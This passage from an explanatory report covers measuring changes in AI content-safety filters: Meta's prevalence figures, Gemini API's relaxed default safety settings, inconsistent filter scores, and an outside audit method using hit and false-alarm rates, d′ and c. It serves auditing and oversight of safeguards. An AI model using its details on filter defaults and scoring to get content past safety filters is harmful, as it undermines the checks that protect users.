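| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More violating posts, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
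| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta linked the second-quarter increase to its work to reduce mistakes, which is good evidence of a trade-off. That evidence depends on Meta's account, though, because a violent news cycle or stricter labeling could also explain the numbers. Comparisons over time may get even harder, because Meta has said it will start using AI tools to measure prevalence.

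A later claim seems more likely to reflect better separation. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that AI systems for detecting sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers, with an error rate over 60% lower. If the systems and reviewers judged the same content, a threshold change alone couldn't produce both improvements. Meta described these as early tests and didn't publish the counts.

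### Default settings in the Gemini API

A provider can also change a filter's behavior by changing its default setting. Developers who use Google's Gemini models through its API can choose how strictly to filter several categories, such as harassment and hate speech. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the filter rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and the developer picks the level at which blocking starts. A developer who doesn't pick one gets the default, which Google has relaxed in stages:

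- **September 2024:** Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024), in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, announced that the filters would no longer apply by default to two new Gemini 1.5 models.
- **November 2025:** Google listed "block none" as the default in most categories for its newer stable models, and blocking from medium probability upwards for the others.
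- **October 2026:** The default was "off" for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

The September 2024 announcement also said that the new models themselves refused less often. A customer who relied on the defaults would have seen fewer unanswered prompts for two reasons, and a count alone wouldn't separate them. The API's response would help, because it marks content the filter blocked, whereas a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text.

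Google Cloud's "block none" and "off" filter settings both let everything through. *Safety and content filters* explains that "block none" still returns the filter's scores and "off" doesn't, so a developer who uses "off" can't check whether the scores have shifted.

A filter can change even when its setting stays the same. Google Cloud doesn't update the filter for a model it has already released, but may update it for the next one. In *Safety Settings not being applied correctly when using the gemini-1.5-pro-002 model*, the developer ChrisMICDUP describes what seems to be an example. With blocking set to high probability only, the older version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rated an abusive message high for harassment and dangerous content and blocked it. The new version rated the same message low for harassment and negligible for dangerous content, so it passed.

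An auditor can't tell from one message whether the new filter separated harmful from harmless content better or worse than the old one. ChrisMICDUP also found the results inconsistent. Perspective API, a separate service that scores text for toxicity, always gave one abusive phrase a 98.8% chance of being toxic, but Gemini once rated the same phrase negligible in every category. An auditor therefore needs to test many messages and repeat each test.

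Documentation isn't a reliable guide to the default. In November 2025, Google listed "block none" as the default for newer models but stated on the same page that the API blocked medium-probability content by default. A setting with the same name can also block different content depending on where it is used. On Google's cloud platform, the API's standard method blocks content if either its probability or its severity reaches the chosen level, while the web console uses only probability. One of Google's sample responses rates a text negligible for probability of hate speech but low for severity. At the strictest setting, the hate speech filter would block that text under the API's standard method but not in the console.

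Google's announcements and documentation describe settings but don't give hit rates or false-alarm rates. They can therefore show that a default changed, but not whether the underlying filter got better at separating harmful from harmless content.

### An outside audit

An outsider can get both rates by running the same private set of test items at regular intervals:

1. Write down the policy line and label about 500 harmful and 500 benign items, including ordinary requests and harmless lookalikes on a range of subjects. Set aside a second, similar set.
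2. Run the first set several times at the start to see how often decisions change by chance.
3. Repeat it on a schedule and after every new model version, once with the default settings and once with fixed ones. Save each decision, score, version number and stated reason for blocking.
4. Compare each item's decision with its earlier ones, then calculate the change in d′ and c.
5. If something has changed, run the second set to confirm it.

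The test items have to stay private because a provider that knew them could train on them or treat them specially. If the filter improves on one set of items but not on a second set, it may have learned the items in the first.

Testing a filter under both default and fixed settings shows whether a default has changed. If the results change only under the default settings, the provider has probably changed the default. If they change under both, something else has changed, such as the scores or the cut-offs behind the setting names.

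Suppose a filter flags 450 of the 500 harmful items and 50 of the benign ones. A month later it flags 400 and 20.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| A month later | 80% | 4% | 2.59 | 0.45 |

The filter's separation seems about the same, but it has become much less ready to flag, which points to a higher threshold. The item-by-item comparison is a further test, because different changes can produce the same totals:

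| Possible explanation | Harmful, no longer flagged | Harmful, newly flagged | Benign, no longer flagged | Benign, newly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold, same scores | 50 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| New classifier | 80 | 30 | 40 | 10 |

If a filter gives the same score every time, raising its threshold can only remove flags. If new flags also appear, the ranking of items has changed, so the provider has probably changed the classifier or its input. If a system's answers vary at random, some decisions will change in both directions even without an update, so the auditor has to compare the counts with those from the initial repeated runs. The auditor should also check whether the changed decisions cluster in a few subjects, which would suggest a new policy line.

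If all 80 changes go in one direction, the 90% confidence interval for the change in d′ is −0.14 to 0.19, which is narrow enough to call separation equivalent within a margin of 0.25. If the second run used new items, the interval would be −0.24 to 0.30, which extends past that margin. The rise in c is clear in either case.

Frequent checks need a strict standard for declaring a change. An auditor who tests weekly at the usual 5% significance level will get two or three false alarms a year. At 0.1%, the auditor would get about one every 19 years, although small changes would take longer to detect.

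### What the audit can't prove

The audit can't prove that the provider moved the threshold, because lowering every score by the same amount would also make all 80 changes go in one direction and give the same d′ and c. The update to Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 shows that an accidental shift can closely resemble a deliberate one. The provider would have to disclose the scores, or the threshold and version history, to settle the question.

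d′ can stay steady even when separation has changed, because each run gives only one point on an ROC curve. With a z-ROC slope of 0.5, raising c by 0.45 would raise d′ by 0.30 if separation stayed the same. If d′ barely moved, separation would have become slightly worse. If the service offers several settings, the auditor can run the items at each one and fit a z-ROC line to the points.

The results also apply only to the audit's own items and account. A provider may give different users different versions of the filter, and live traffic may change in ways that a fixed set of items can't reflect. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) raises the second limitation for existing audits of live systems, including a project by Dai and colleagues that probes such systems repeatedly. A series of refusal rates can separate threshold from discriminability only if it covers benign prompts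 as well as harmful ones.

Faulkner and colleagues propose that a company using a filter train a second model to predict whether each of the filter's decisions is correct. This could work on live traffic that privacy rules stop people from reading. They tested the approach on each of 13 labeled datasets after training on the other 12. For the Granite Guardian filter, the best version of the second model judged 84% of decisions correctly, compared with 58% for assuming the filter was always right. For Qwen3Guard, the increase was from 68% to 79%, and the best version helped on only 6 of the 13 datasets. The second model's errors could also shift when traffic does, so a change in its estimates might not come from a change in the filter.
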